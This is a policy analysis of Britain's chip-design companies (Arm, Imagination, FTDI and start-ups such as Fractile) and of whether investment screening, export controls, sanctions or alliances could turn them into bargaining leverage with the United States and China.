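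Two US senators, Katie Britt and Adam Schiff, have proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would go further by making foreign-owned suppliers of instruction sets license them to American companies on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Telecoms companies already accept such terms for patents that an industry standard requires. It isn't clear how the rule would apply if the British government ordered Arm to refuse a licence, but Arm could face conflicting orders from Britain and the United States, which has jurisdiction over its largest customers.

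### Imagination Technologies

Imagination, based north of London, designs graphics processors and other blocks that customers put into their own chips. In April 2017 Apple, which provided about half of Imagination's revenue, announced that it would stop using the company's designs within two years. Imagination's shares lost more than half their value in a day, and the company put itself up for sale.

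Imagination's buyer was Canyon Bridge, a private equity firm based in California whose money came mainly from China Reform, an investment company owned by the Chinese state. Canyon Bridge agreed to pay £550 million in September 2017. That same month, President Trump blocked it from buying Lattice, an American chip company, on national security grounds. The Imagination deal avoided a similar review in Washington because it excluded the company's American subsidiary, MIPS, which Imagination sold to another buyer. The British government did not intervene.

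Apple found Imagination's designs harder to abandon than it had suggested, and signed a new licence in January 2020. By then Imagination was in a dispute with its owner. In April 2020 China Reform tried to appoint four of its own representatives to the board. After ministers and MPs objected, the company cancelled the meeting to approve them. The chief executive, Ron Black, left, and other senior executives resigned. Black said he had resisted a plan to move the company's technology to China, and an employment tribunal later found that Imagination had dismissed him unfairly.

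The government had influenced the board without using formal powers, which suggests political pressure can work on a company that needs British goodwill. But the pressure affected only who sat on the board, and Imagination went on licensing designs to Chinese companies. These included Moore Threads and Biren, two designers of graphics and AI processors, which the United States put on its Entity List in October 2023. In 2024 the research charity UK-China Transparency alleged that Imagination had taught some Chinese customers much more about its technology than an ordinary licence would require. Imagination said it had always complied with export law.

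Both statements could be true. A company can teach a customer a great deal without exporting anything on the control list, especially if the customer is buying training in processor design rather than a particular fast processor. Export licensing can therefore easily miss a gradual transfer of skill.

Canyon Bridge still owned Imagination in October 2024 (Welstead, 2024, *Experts warn UK semiconductor firms are at risk from global trade war*). Welstead describes a study of 61 leading British semiconductor firms by researchers at Sussex University and King's College London. On average, American investors held 27.5% of these firms' shares and British investors held 21.9%. Chinese investors had stakes in 36 of the 61, though the researchers found no sign that these investors were acting together. Joseph Baines of King's College thought the Chinese stakes could expose British firms to American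 pressure, and the American foundry rules of November 2026 have since done so for any designer with a Chinese parent.

### What the National Security and Investment Act can do

The National Security and Investment Act, which took effect in January 2022, gives ministers much broader powers to review deals than they had when SoftBank bought Arm. They can review a purchase of shares or voting rights that gives the buyer control or significant influence over a company. They can also review purchases of assets, which include designs, source code, algorithms and trade secrets. Even a licence can qualify for review, because it lets the customer use the design.

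Buyers of large stakes in 17 sensitive sectors must notify the government before completing the deal. Notification is voluntary for assets and technology licences, as Armstrong Teasdale's *First Prohibition Order under U.K. NSI Act 2021 Targets Licence of IP* explains. Ministers can call in an unreported deal, usually for up to five years afterwards, and then clear it, attach conditions, block it or reverse it. The government received more than 1,100 notifications in the year to March 2025 and called in only about 5% for a full review, according to the law firm CMS's briefing *UK High Court rejects second challenge under UK investment screening regime*.

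The orders most relevant to chip design show how differently ministers have used the Act.

| Date of order | What the buyer wanted | Buyer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Licence for Manchester University's vision sensors | Beijing Infinite Vision Technology | Blocked |
| August 2022 | Pulsic, a Bristol maker of chip-design software | Super Orange, of Hong Kong | Blocked |
| November 2024 | 80.2% of the chip firm FTDI, already bought in 2021 | A Chinese-owned holding company | Buyer must sell |
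| May 2026 | Plessey Semiconductors | Haylo Labs, which has Chinese backing | Approved with conditions |
| August 2026 | Birmingham University's patent applications for atom-beam lithography | Lace Lithography, of Norway | Approved with conditions |

#### Manchester's sensors and Pulsic

The University of Manchester's SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 sensors put a small processor beside each pixel, so a camera can analyse a scene without first sending every image to a separate computer. This would be useful in both factory robots and guided weapons. A proposed licence would have let a Chinese company develop and sell products based on the sensors. The UK government (2022) blocked the licence in its first order to stop a deal under the National Security and Investment Act. It said that the technology had both civilian and military uses and that the risk would arise when the company received the intellectual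 property.

For designs, the Act works best when the seller cooperates. The university is thought to have notified the government itself. A less cautious seller might have delivered the files first. A minister who found out later could order the customer to stop using them, but could do little to enforce that order in Beijing.

Pulsic's software arranges and connects the components of custom circuits, including analogue ones that general design programs handle poorly. Ministers were concerned that a hostile owner could help build advanced chips for military use, and could alter the software to add hidden features to other companies' chips. The second risk would exist even if China already had equally good software, because Pulsic's customers would be relying on a program controlled by the new owner.

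#### FTDI

FTDI, a Scottish company, designs chips that connect equipment to computers through USB ports. A Chinese-owned buyer completed its purchase of the company in December 2021, a few weeks before the Act took effect. Ministers could still review the deal because the Act covers deals made since November 2020. They began a review nearly two years after the sale and ordered the buyer to give up its stake a year later. They feared that British technology would move to China and that someone could use FTDI's ownership to disrupt essential services, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK court confirms high bar to challenging government's FDI decisions*.

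FTDI's owner went to court and lost. In July 2026 ministers approved the sale of the stake to Willow Vision, with requirements about payments, communications and FTDI's later activities. The UK government's *Acquisition of an 80.2% shareholding in Future Technology Devices International Limited* (2026) gives the reason as the risk that FTDI's past ownership could still pose to infrastructure using its products. Ministers had forced the owner out more than four and a half years after the first purchase, but this could not remove any knowledge the owner had gained in that time.

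#### Birmingham's patents

Lace Lithography is trying to print circuit patterns with a beam of helium atoms instead of light. The beam is about as wide as a hydrogen atom, according to 3DTested's *Norwegian start up raises 40 million for helium atom beam lithography*, so in principle it could draw much finer features than an EUV machine. Lace was founded in 2023 and has more than 50 employees, some in Britain. It has not shown that it can print wafers fast enough for a factory, and many promising alternatives to conventional lithography have failed to do so.

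*Norway's Lace gains conditional UK approval to buy Birmingham University chip IP* (Menon, 2026) reported the conditional approval on 5 August. Norway is a close ally, so the case shows that ministers do not use the Act only against China. They also chose to control an early-stage technology that might become a chokepoint in ten or twenty years, while they could still easily set terms. If atom-beam lithography succeeds, though, a Norwegian company will probably sell the machines.

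### Stopping a sale and directing exports

Ministers can make an order under the Act only in response to a particular acquisition, such as the purchase of a company or of new rights over its assets. SoftBank's purchase of Arm and Canyon Bridge's purchase of Imagination happened too early for the Act to apply. Ministers could review a future sale of either company, but they can't use the Act to tell the present owners how to run the companies.

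The Manchester case may offer a way round this. If a university's licence to a Chinese company counts as the acquisition of an asset, a new Arm licence to a Chinese company appears to count as one too. Ministers might therefore be able to block the licensing of a design too slow for the export control list. They would have to show that the transaction created a risk to national security and that their order was necessary and proportionate.

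Judges have so far given ministers wide discretion. The High Court rejected the first two challenges to orders under the Act, including FTDI's. But a minister who blocked an Arm licence to win a tariff cut would struggle to describe that as protecting national security, and any public offer to lift the order in exchange would be evidence against the government. Japan had the same difficulty with its 2019 controls on South Korea.

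When ministers approve a deal, they can attach conditions on how the company operates. When an American group bought Oxford Nanoscience, which makes equipment for quantum research, ministers required it to keep certain capabilities in Britain and continue supplying the government (UK government, *Acquisition of 100% of shareholding in Oxford Nanoscience Limited*, 2025). Ministers could demand similar promises about Arm's research in Cambridge, and perhaps a say over moving patents abroad, but only if SoftBank decided to sell Arm. Those promises would protect supply to Britain but would not let ministers bargain with Arm's exports to other countries.

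| What ministers might want | National Security and Investment Act | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| To keep a hostile buyer from taking over a design firm | Yes | No |
| To stop a listed design from going to a foreign customer | Possibly, if the licence creates a security risk | Yes, if it leaves from Britain |
| To keep a firm's research in Britain | Only as a condition of a sale | No |
| To make a firm supply a particular foreign customer | Not in practice | No |

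The last row matters most for bargaining, because ministers can withdraw their own objection to a sale but can't stop Arm, its owner or the American government from refusing it.

### Dutch protection of ASML and control of Nexperia

ASML is much harder to buy than Arm was. It has no controlling shareholder, but an independent foundation holds an option to buy preference shares that would give it half the votes. The foundation could use this option to block a hostile takeover while ASML looked for an alternative. The Dutch government can also review purchases of sensitive technology companies under a law that took effect in 2023. Arm's directors had no comparable defence in 2016. The British Takeover Code generally bars a board from obstructing a bid without its shareholders' approval, and Arm's shareholders wanted to accept SoftBank's offer.

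These defences can stop a foreign parent from moving ASML abroad, but they did not put its exports beyond the reach of American law.

The Dutch government went further with Nexperia, a maker of simple, inexpensive chips that belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. Britain had already used its new Act in November 2022 to make Nexperia sell a chip factory in Newport, Wales, which the American company Vishay bought in 2024. China complained about the British order but did not cut off supplies.

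On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to take power over Nexperia. For up to a year he could block or reverse decisions about moving its assets, technology or staff. He said serious management failures threatened the company's knowledge and production in Europe. An Amsterdam court separately suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and transferred control of nearly all the shares to others.

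The United States also played a part. The day before the order, it had extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm, and Wingtech was on the list. Court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace its chief executive to get an exemption. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

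China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. The company made most of its wafers in Europe but cut and packaged about 70% of its finished chips at a plant in Dongguan. The chips were cheap, but carmakers used hundreds in every vehicle and could not quickly approve substitutes. Honda had to stop production at a plant in Mexico within weeks, and Volkswagen warned of possible stoppages.

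China began allowing some exports again after Trump and Xi met on 30 October. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November and called this a gesture of goodwill. The court's measures stayed in place, and the company's European and Chinese parts kept fighting over wafers, payments and who was in charge.

The Dutch government had legal control of the head office, while the packaging that turned wafers into products was physically under China's control. China's position was stronger in the short run because car factories ran out of chips before the Dutch order had achieved much. If the British government tried to take control of Arm, it would not face such an immediate stoppage, because Arm's licensees already have their designs and Arm doesn't package its customers' chips in China.

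Arm's weak point in China is Arm China, the company that sublicenses its designs there. Arm sold 51% of it to local investors in 2018, and neither Arm nor SoftBank controls it. In June 2020 Arm China's board voted to dismiss its chief executive, Allen Wu, but he refused to leave. He still held the company's official seal, which Chinese law treats much like a binding signature, and he stayed in charge until April 2022. If Britain seized control of Arm to use it against China, the Chinese government could encourage Arm China to keep the designs it had, stop paying royalties and continue serving Chinese customers on its own.

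## Britain's attempts and options to bargain with its design niche

British politicians often talked about technological leverage in 2026. The main government plan for AI chips, published that June, allocates most of its money to a supercomputer and does not propose using Arm's designs in a negotiation.

### What politicians and advisers have asked for

Rishi Sunak, prime minister from 2022 to 2024, has argued for a British chokepoint. Dylan credits him with suggesting an "ASML strategy" of "occupying choke points". Sunak explained his thinking in *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of *Tools and Weapons*, the podcast presented by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. He thought only the United States and China could realistically hope to own a complete set of AI technologies, and that a medium-sized country should instead make itself "not independent but indispensable" in parts of a few supply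 chains. If another government then threatened to withhold something from that country, the country could make a similar threat in return.

Sunak was by then an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic, which would both lose business if European governments tried to replace American technology. He also told Elliott (2026), in *Rishi Sunak On AI*, that he was suspicious of ministers "picking winners". That view is hard to reconcile with his strategy, because a government can't build a chokepoint without choosing which technology to back.

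The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, proposed a different kind of bargaining, in which Britain would negotiate as a nation for what its chip start-ups lack, including licences for design software, foundries' process design kits and space on shared test wafers. Trade agreements could include these. The council's advice, *Building a Sovereign AI Chip Design Industry in the UK* (McKeown, Klein, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), set a target of 50 new British AI chip products in five years, which the council thought would contribute to a need for 12,000 more chip designers. It did not suggest what Britain might give in return for the help it sought. Arm's chief architect contributed to the advice, but the council mentioned Arm mainly as a past success that now "feels to some like a lost opportunity".

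Liz Kendall, then the Technology Secretary, made leverage an explicit aim in a speech in April 2026. According to the UK government's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, a country that wanted leverage had to be "a keystone in the global tech architecture". She proposed backing more British AI companies and working with other middle powers, partly on standards for how people use AI. The hardware plan followed in June. It aimed to gain "strategic leverage" and make Britain an "indispensable partner".

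Sunak and Kendall both wanted Britain to be indispensable, but Sunak wanted a way to retaliate, while Kendall wanted Britain to be so useful that nobody would leave it out. Kendall's approach requires no threat and so doesn't frighten customers, but it offers less protection if a partner decides it can manage without Britain.

### What the AI Hardware Plan pays for

The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) promises more than £1.1 billion of public and private investment. Its main items add up to £1.118 billion.

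| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| A supercomputer for AI researchers, including £400 million for specialised chips | £750 million |
| A venture capital fund for hardware companies, led by the American firm Playground Global | Up to £150 million |
| Grants, prototypes and a testing laboratory | £120 million |
| Bursaries, doctoral training and other skills programmes | £80 million |
| Research on hardware security | £18 million |

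About two-thirds of the money therefore goes on one computer. The £400 million for its chips includes a £150 million advance market commitment, in which the government promises to buy a new kind of chip before companies have finished developing it. These chips are for inference, which means running a trained AI model. A guaranteed customer is valuable to a start-up, but the plan doesn't reserve the purchases for British firms.

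UnHerd (2026) contrasted Britain's £1.1 billion plan with a Goldman Sachs forecast that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet will spend $5.3 trillion over five years. At that rate, the four companies would spend £1.1 billion in about half a day. Britain could still become important in a small, neglected part of the supply chain, but it can't hope to do so by outspending anyone.

The plan describes Arm as a national strength and a partner in training engineers, and a separate scheme gives British researchers access to Arm's designs. The plan also offers exporters finance and help with licence applications. The published policy therefore aims to sell more British technology abroad, though officials may have privately considered restricting Arm's sales. Ministers would be unlikely to publicise such a scheme because it would alarm Arm's customers.

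Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and his government has kept the emphasis on hardware. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Financial Times that making AI chips in Britain was central to reindustrialising the country, according to The News International's *Britain bets on chips to power its AI ambitions* (2026).

### Deals with Washington and other allies

In September 2025, during President Trump's state visit, Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, which covered cooperation on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. American companies announced large investments in British data centres at the same time. The deal was a memorandum of understanding, so neither government could enforce it. The United States suspended work on the deal that December because it was dissatisfied with wider trade talks. Its complaints included Britain's digital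 services tax and food standards.

Chip design may have come up in private, but the disagreements that became public were about taxes and access to the British market. A British government controls both directly and can change them in exchange for concessions, whereas to bargain with chip design it would have to force Arm to cooperate.

A month after the deal, Cambridge University's Bennett School (2025) warned that a government is vulnerable if it has access to technology but no power to enforce terms, such as one that can't audit the algorithms running its energy grids.

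Britain has also joined groups and partnerships with other allies. In 2024 it entered the EU's Chips Joint Undertaking, which funds semiconductor research, and in December 2025 it took part in the first summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and AI supply chains. ITPro's *The UK is in prime position to become a global leader* lists technology partnerships with Germany, France, Canada and Japan. Countries join such arrangements by contributing money or expertise, so the arrangements are closer to Kendall's idea of indispensability than to Sunak's.

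#### The restrictions on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 Britain faced the kind of pressure that Sunak had described when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced AI models for users outside the United States. The order cut off European users for nearly three weeks, until Washington lifted it after negotiations with the company, according to *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026).

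British commentators mostly called for more self-reliance and a wider choice of partners. Saran (2026), in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, wrote that Britain could not rely on allies and should improve funding for start-ups. In July, Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argued that a strategy based only on closeness to the United States looked "less sensible with every passing day". It called for the government's Sovereign AI Fund to support open-source projects with European and Commonwealth partners.

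Threatening to withhold Arm's designs would have achieved little, because an American company that received no new designs for three weeks would barely have noticed, whereas British users lost access to the AI models immediately.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had already obtained early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, and was the only organisation outside the United States to do so, according to *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). Cavanaugh and Singer attribute this to the trust the institute has earned. This access is a better example of British indispensability than anything involving chips, although it didn't exempt the rest of the country from the American order.

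### Withholding designs from China

Under existing law, British ministers could refuse every licence to send export-controlled processor designs to China. This would have little effect, since Arm already steers Chinese customers towards slower cores that need no licence. To hurt China much, Britain would have to block exports of the ordinary cores used in phones, cars and most servers.

Ministers could add those cores to the export control list by amending the regulations, as they did for AI chips in 2024. But the Export Control Act ties such controls to purposes like national security and international obligations. Ministers would have to argue that a phone processor was a security risk, and would then face the same difficulty in bargaining that Japan did in 2019.

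Sanctions would suit bargaining better. The Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 lets ministers restrict trade to further a foreign policy objective, so they could name a demand and lift the sanctions once China met it. The restrictions also cover British companies' conduct abroad, so they would bind Arm's British companies everywhere, though probably not an American subsidiary acting by itself. But sanctioning China's phone and chip companies would be much more hostile than refusing a few licences.

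#### How much revenue is at risk

Arm's sales in China give a rough idea of what it could lose there. China provided 19% of Arm's revenue in the year to March 2025. If that share was the same the following year, when Arm's total revenue was $4.92 billion, its Chinese sales were worth about $930 million.

| | Arm | ASML |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $4.92 billion (year to March 2026) | More than €32 billion (2025) |
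| China's share | 19% (year to March 2025) | 29.1% (2025) |
| Estimated revenue from China | About $930 million | More than €9.3 billion |

Arm has roughly a tenth as much money at stake as ASML, based on Casteels's figure for ASML's total revenue. The true amount for Arm may be lower, because China's share of its revenue had been falling. If that share were 15%, Arm would have about $740 million at stake.

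Arm would probably not lose all of this in the first year. Licences and other fees made up 47% of its total revenue, and royalties 53%. If its Chinese revenue divides in the same way, a ban on new designs would first threaten about $440 million in fees. The remaining $490 million or so in royalties would shrink over several years as customers replaced older chips, unless the ban also stopped them from paying for designs they already had.

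The cost of an embargo could rise quickly if Arm's finished processors sell well. If they brought in the $15 billion a year that Arm expects, and China accounted for 19% of that, another $2.85 billion a year would be at risk.

An embargo on chip designs would do China less damage than one on lithography machines, though it also looks cheaper. Chinese licensees, including Huawei, would keep the designs they already have. Phone makers could still buy finished Arm-based processors from Qualcomm, unless the United States stopped those sales too. The embargo would most hurt Chinese companies, such as Xiaomi, that design their own chips around Arm's newest cores.

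#### How China might respond

China could retaliate before the embargo had much effect. If Arm China stopped paying royalties, Arm's loss would be immediate instead of gradual. China could also withhold rare earths or other materials from British manufacturers, as it has done to put pressure on Japan and the United States. When the United States lifted restrictions on design software in exchange for rare earths in 2025, it had other restrictions to offer as well, while Britain has few.

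An embargo would give Chinese companies another reason to move to RISC-V. In *The Limits of Leverage*, guywj compares using a chokepoint to a bee sting: "you can use it, but then you lose it". Adversaries know this, which makes the threat less believable. The comparison fits Arm fairly well, because Chinese companies already have RISC-V cores and would keep improving them in the years before the embargo hurt.

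Britain could still deny China advanced designs for security reasons and accept the lost sales, but it would find it hard to get a concession from Beijing by doing so.

### Threatening to withhold designs from the United States

Arm's designs are in more important American products than ever, which might strengthen a British threat to restrict exports to the United States. Arm can export most listed technology there under an open general licence. Ministers could remove the United States from that licence without new legislation, then delay or refuse individual applications. To restrict ordinary cores, they would need broader export controls or sanctions against Britain's closest military ally.

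These measures would not cover some of the technology. Arm developed its fastest server cores in the United States, and its American subsidiary might be able to keep supplying customers there. Arm would also have a strong incentive to move more work to that subsidiary.

Arm could lose much more revenue in North America than in China. North America provided about 42% of Arm's revenue in 2021, according to figures its executive gave to MPs. The same share of Arm's latest annual revenue would be just over $2 billion, and the real figure is probably higher because American cloud companies have bought so much Arm technology since 2021.

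American companies would feel the effects slowly. After failing to buy Arm, Nvidia said in 2022 that it would keep a 20-year Arm licence, and Qualcomm's architecture licence runs until 2033. Others already have the cores for their next products. A complete embargo could seriously disrupt their plans for the 2030s, but they would have time to lobby Congress, sue Arm or prepare another architecture.

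Washington could respond much faster. It could refuse to approve British chip designers under its foundry rules or require licences for the software they use. Congress could also pass Senators Britt and Schiff's proposal to make foreign-owned suppliers license instruction sets to American companies.

Cloud computing would be a more serious vulnerability than any of these. *We're Going To Need A Bigger Stick* (Martin, 2026) quotes Dan Howl of BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, describing "an acute dependency" on services such as Amazon's. The health service, the Ministry of Defence, the tax authority, the police and the courts all rely on them. Losing these services would cause chaos within hours, whereas the trouble from losing Arm's future designs would be spread over years.

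Martin also notes that few people expect Washington to go that far, because it would do enormous damage to American companies. But the United States doesn't need to, since it has many milder ways to pressure Britain. A British threat over Arm would fail at least two of Dylan's three conditions for leverage, because Britain would probably suffer more than the United States and could not withstand escalation for long enough.

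On the most favourable reading of Sunak's argument, the threat might have some value as a last resort. If Washington had already cut off essential services, Britain would have much less to lose by blocking Arm's exports, and American officials might take that into account before cutting them off. Even then, Britain would need to survive for years without American technology before the embargo caused comparable harm.

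guywj raises a practical objection to any plan of this kind, which is that Western governments have little experience of making private companies take part in economic conflict. Arm's directors would be choosing between a British order and their largest market. SoftBank would be likely to press them to find a legal way to keep supplying it.

### Offering cooperation within a group of allies

Britain could instead offer to restrict exports to China alongside its allies and ask Washington, rather than Beijing, for something in return. Ministers could do this without a new kind of law, by signing an agreement with the other governments and adding the relevant designs to the control list, much as they adopted shared controls on emerging technologies in 2025. They would also have a genuine security reason for the controls.

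A possible deal might look like this:

- Britain would control exports to China of future data-centre processor designs, including those that fall below the present performance limits.
- The United States would approve British chip designers as a group, so that none of them lost access to TSMC when their temporary status ran out in 2027.
- Both governments would guarantee each other's researchers and companies some access to advanced AI models and to chip-design software.

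The American side of this deal would be valuable to Britain because it would protect small companies that can't wait long for approval and secure some of the technology that McKeown and colleagues wanted Britain to negotiate for. The deal would mainly hurt Arm, which would lose sales to companies such as ByteDance, and the Chinese customers. Britain would also have to expect a response from Beijing. RUSI's *Why the Netherlands Must Hold the Line on ASML* warns the Netherlands of similar risks in agreeing to more American controls.

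Washington's answer would depend on whether it needed British help. British controls would fill a gap in American law, which gives Washington little authority over Cambridge designs with very little American content.

The United States could also fill that gap itself by lowering its threshold for American content to zero, as it did for some of ASML's machines in 2023. Britain's offer is therefore most valuable while American officials still prefer an agreement to a unilateral rule. If they were already drafting such a rule, they would have little reason to make concessions for British cooperation.

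#### A group without the United States

Middle powers could also form a group to protect each other from American or Chinese pressure. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* lists four strategies: specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing sovereignty with other countries, and hedging by using technology from several places. Chip design looks too weak a specialisation for Britain to use alone, which is an argument for combining it with shared sovereignty.

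In principle, Britain's processor designs, Dutch lithography machines and Japanese photoresists would be much harder to replace together than separately. The Bennett School (2026) notes more generally that middle powers sit in different parts of the supply chain and hold "different bargaining levers". A coalition of such countries might promise to respond jointly if a larger power cut off any member. This would resemble the advice in the Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* to keep leverage within allied coalitions as a deterrent and not use it routinely.

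Such a promise would be difficult to keep. ASML's sales to China are about ten times Arm's, so the Netherlands would lose far more revenue than Britain from a joint embargo on China. Britain, the Netherlands and Japan all depend on the United States for defence. Casteels doubts that even the EU can act as a single power on export controls, and a group that included Britain and Japan would have no common institutions to decide when a member should cut off supplies.

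The political scientist Henry Farrell, who developed the idea of weaponised interdependence with Newman, has given smaller countries advice that supports part of this approach. He told Martin that they should first find alternative suppliers and then look for "at least a medium-sized cudgel" to push back with. In October, Farrell (2026) warned in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* that when everyone tries to use chokepoints, everyone becomes less secure. A country that builds a chokepoint for defence gives its partners a reason to look for other suppliers, since they can't be sure how a future government will use it.

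### What could strengthen Britain's position

#### Nvidia and the large cloud companies

The best argument for British leverage is that the AI industry has come to depend on Arm. Nvidia puts Arm-based processors beside some of its graphics chips, and more than half of the servers at the largest cloud companies use Arm technology. Leaving Arm would be expensive, so these customers depend on it much more than they did when SoftBank bought the company in 2016.

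Chip companies' dependence on Arm gives power mainly to Arm, which can charge more for its new designs. The British government could use that dependence only by restricting Arm, and the customers have ways to limit the damage. Server companies can still buy x86 processors from Intel and AMD. Nvidia is adapting its software to RISC-V, and a serious British threat would probably make it spend more on that work. Britain's influence is hard to use because it would be greatest if these companies trusted Britain never to interfere.

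#### CHERI

Hardware security is another British strength, and the best-known example is CHERI. It changes how a processor handles pointers, the values a program uses to find data in memory. An ordinary pointer contains little more than an address, so a faulty or malicious program can use it to reach data it should not touch. A CHERI pointer also records which area of memory the program may use and what it may do there. The processor checks these limits each time the program uses the pointer, so a program with permission to read a 64-byte block cannot use that pointer to read a 65th byte.

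CHERI prevents many of the errors that attackers exploit to take over computers. The hardware plan describes it as a British technology that can remove whole classes of security flaws. If governments and banks required such protection, companies that already knew how to build it would have an advantage, and many of them might be British.

But Britain could not withhold CHERI. Researchers at Cambridge developed it with SRI International, an American research institute, and the US military's research agency helped pay for it. They published the specification, so Arm can use it and so can RISC-V designers anywhere. CHERI could still give Britain strong influence over security standards, one of the things Kendall wanted from cooperation with other middle powers. The £18 million for security research in the hardware plan would be a cheap way to keep that influence.

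#### New chip companies

Cavanaugh and Singer see more potential in young companies such as Fractile and OLIX. They think Britain could offer these companies' technology to the United States and China in return for access to those countries' AI. These companies are a better basis for bargaining than Arm in one respect, because the government is an investor in or early customer of some of them and can influence them before they have powerful owners and thousands of foreign customers.

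The field is small but growing. In July 2025 McKeown and colleagues named Fractile as the typical British AI-chip start-up and wrote that there were very few others. The hardware plan lists five leading firms, but its definition is broader and includes optical equipment. Oriole Networks, for example, uses light to connect the processors in a data centre. It is testing its technology with AMD and expects a wider launch in 2027.

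Fractile raised £165 million in May 2026. That would pay for roughly one leading-edge chip, which McKeown and colleagues estimated costs $50–100 million to design and about $100 million to manufacture. None of these companies yet supplies anything that the United States or China would struggle to replace. They also rely on foreign foundries and mostly American design software, so Washington could probably stop their production more easily than Britain could use it as leverage.

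The more successful companies are likely to attract foreign buyers. Howl called this "the real problem", because the British market is too small for the best companies to grow in, and technology founders tend to sell. Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014 for $400 million, according to Martin. Ministers can now block a similar sale on security grounds, but doing so often could discourage investors. guywj adds that founders may avoid setting up in a country that treats its companies as weapons.

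The government could ask for some protection earlier, when a company needs money or a first customer. In return for investment from the Sovereign AI Fund or an order for the new supercomputer, a start-up might agree to keep its main research team in Britain and give ministers early notice of any sale. These terms would make the company more likely to still be British if anyone abroad ever came to depend on it, though they would not create that dependence.
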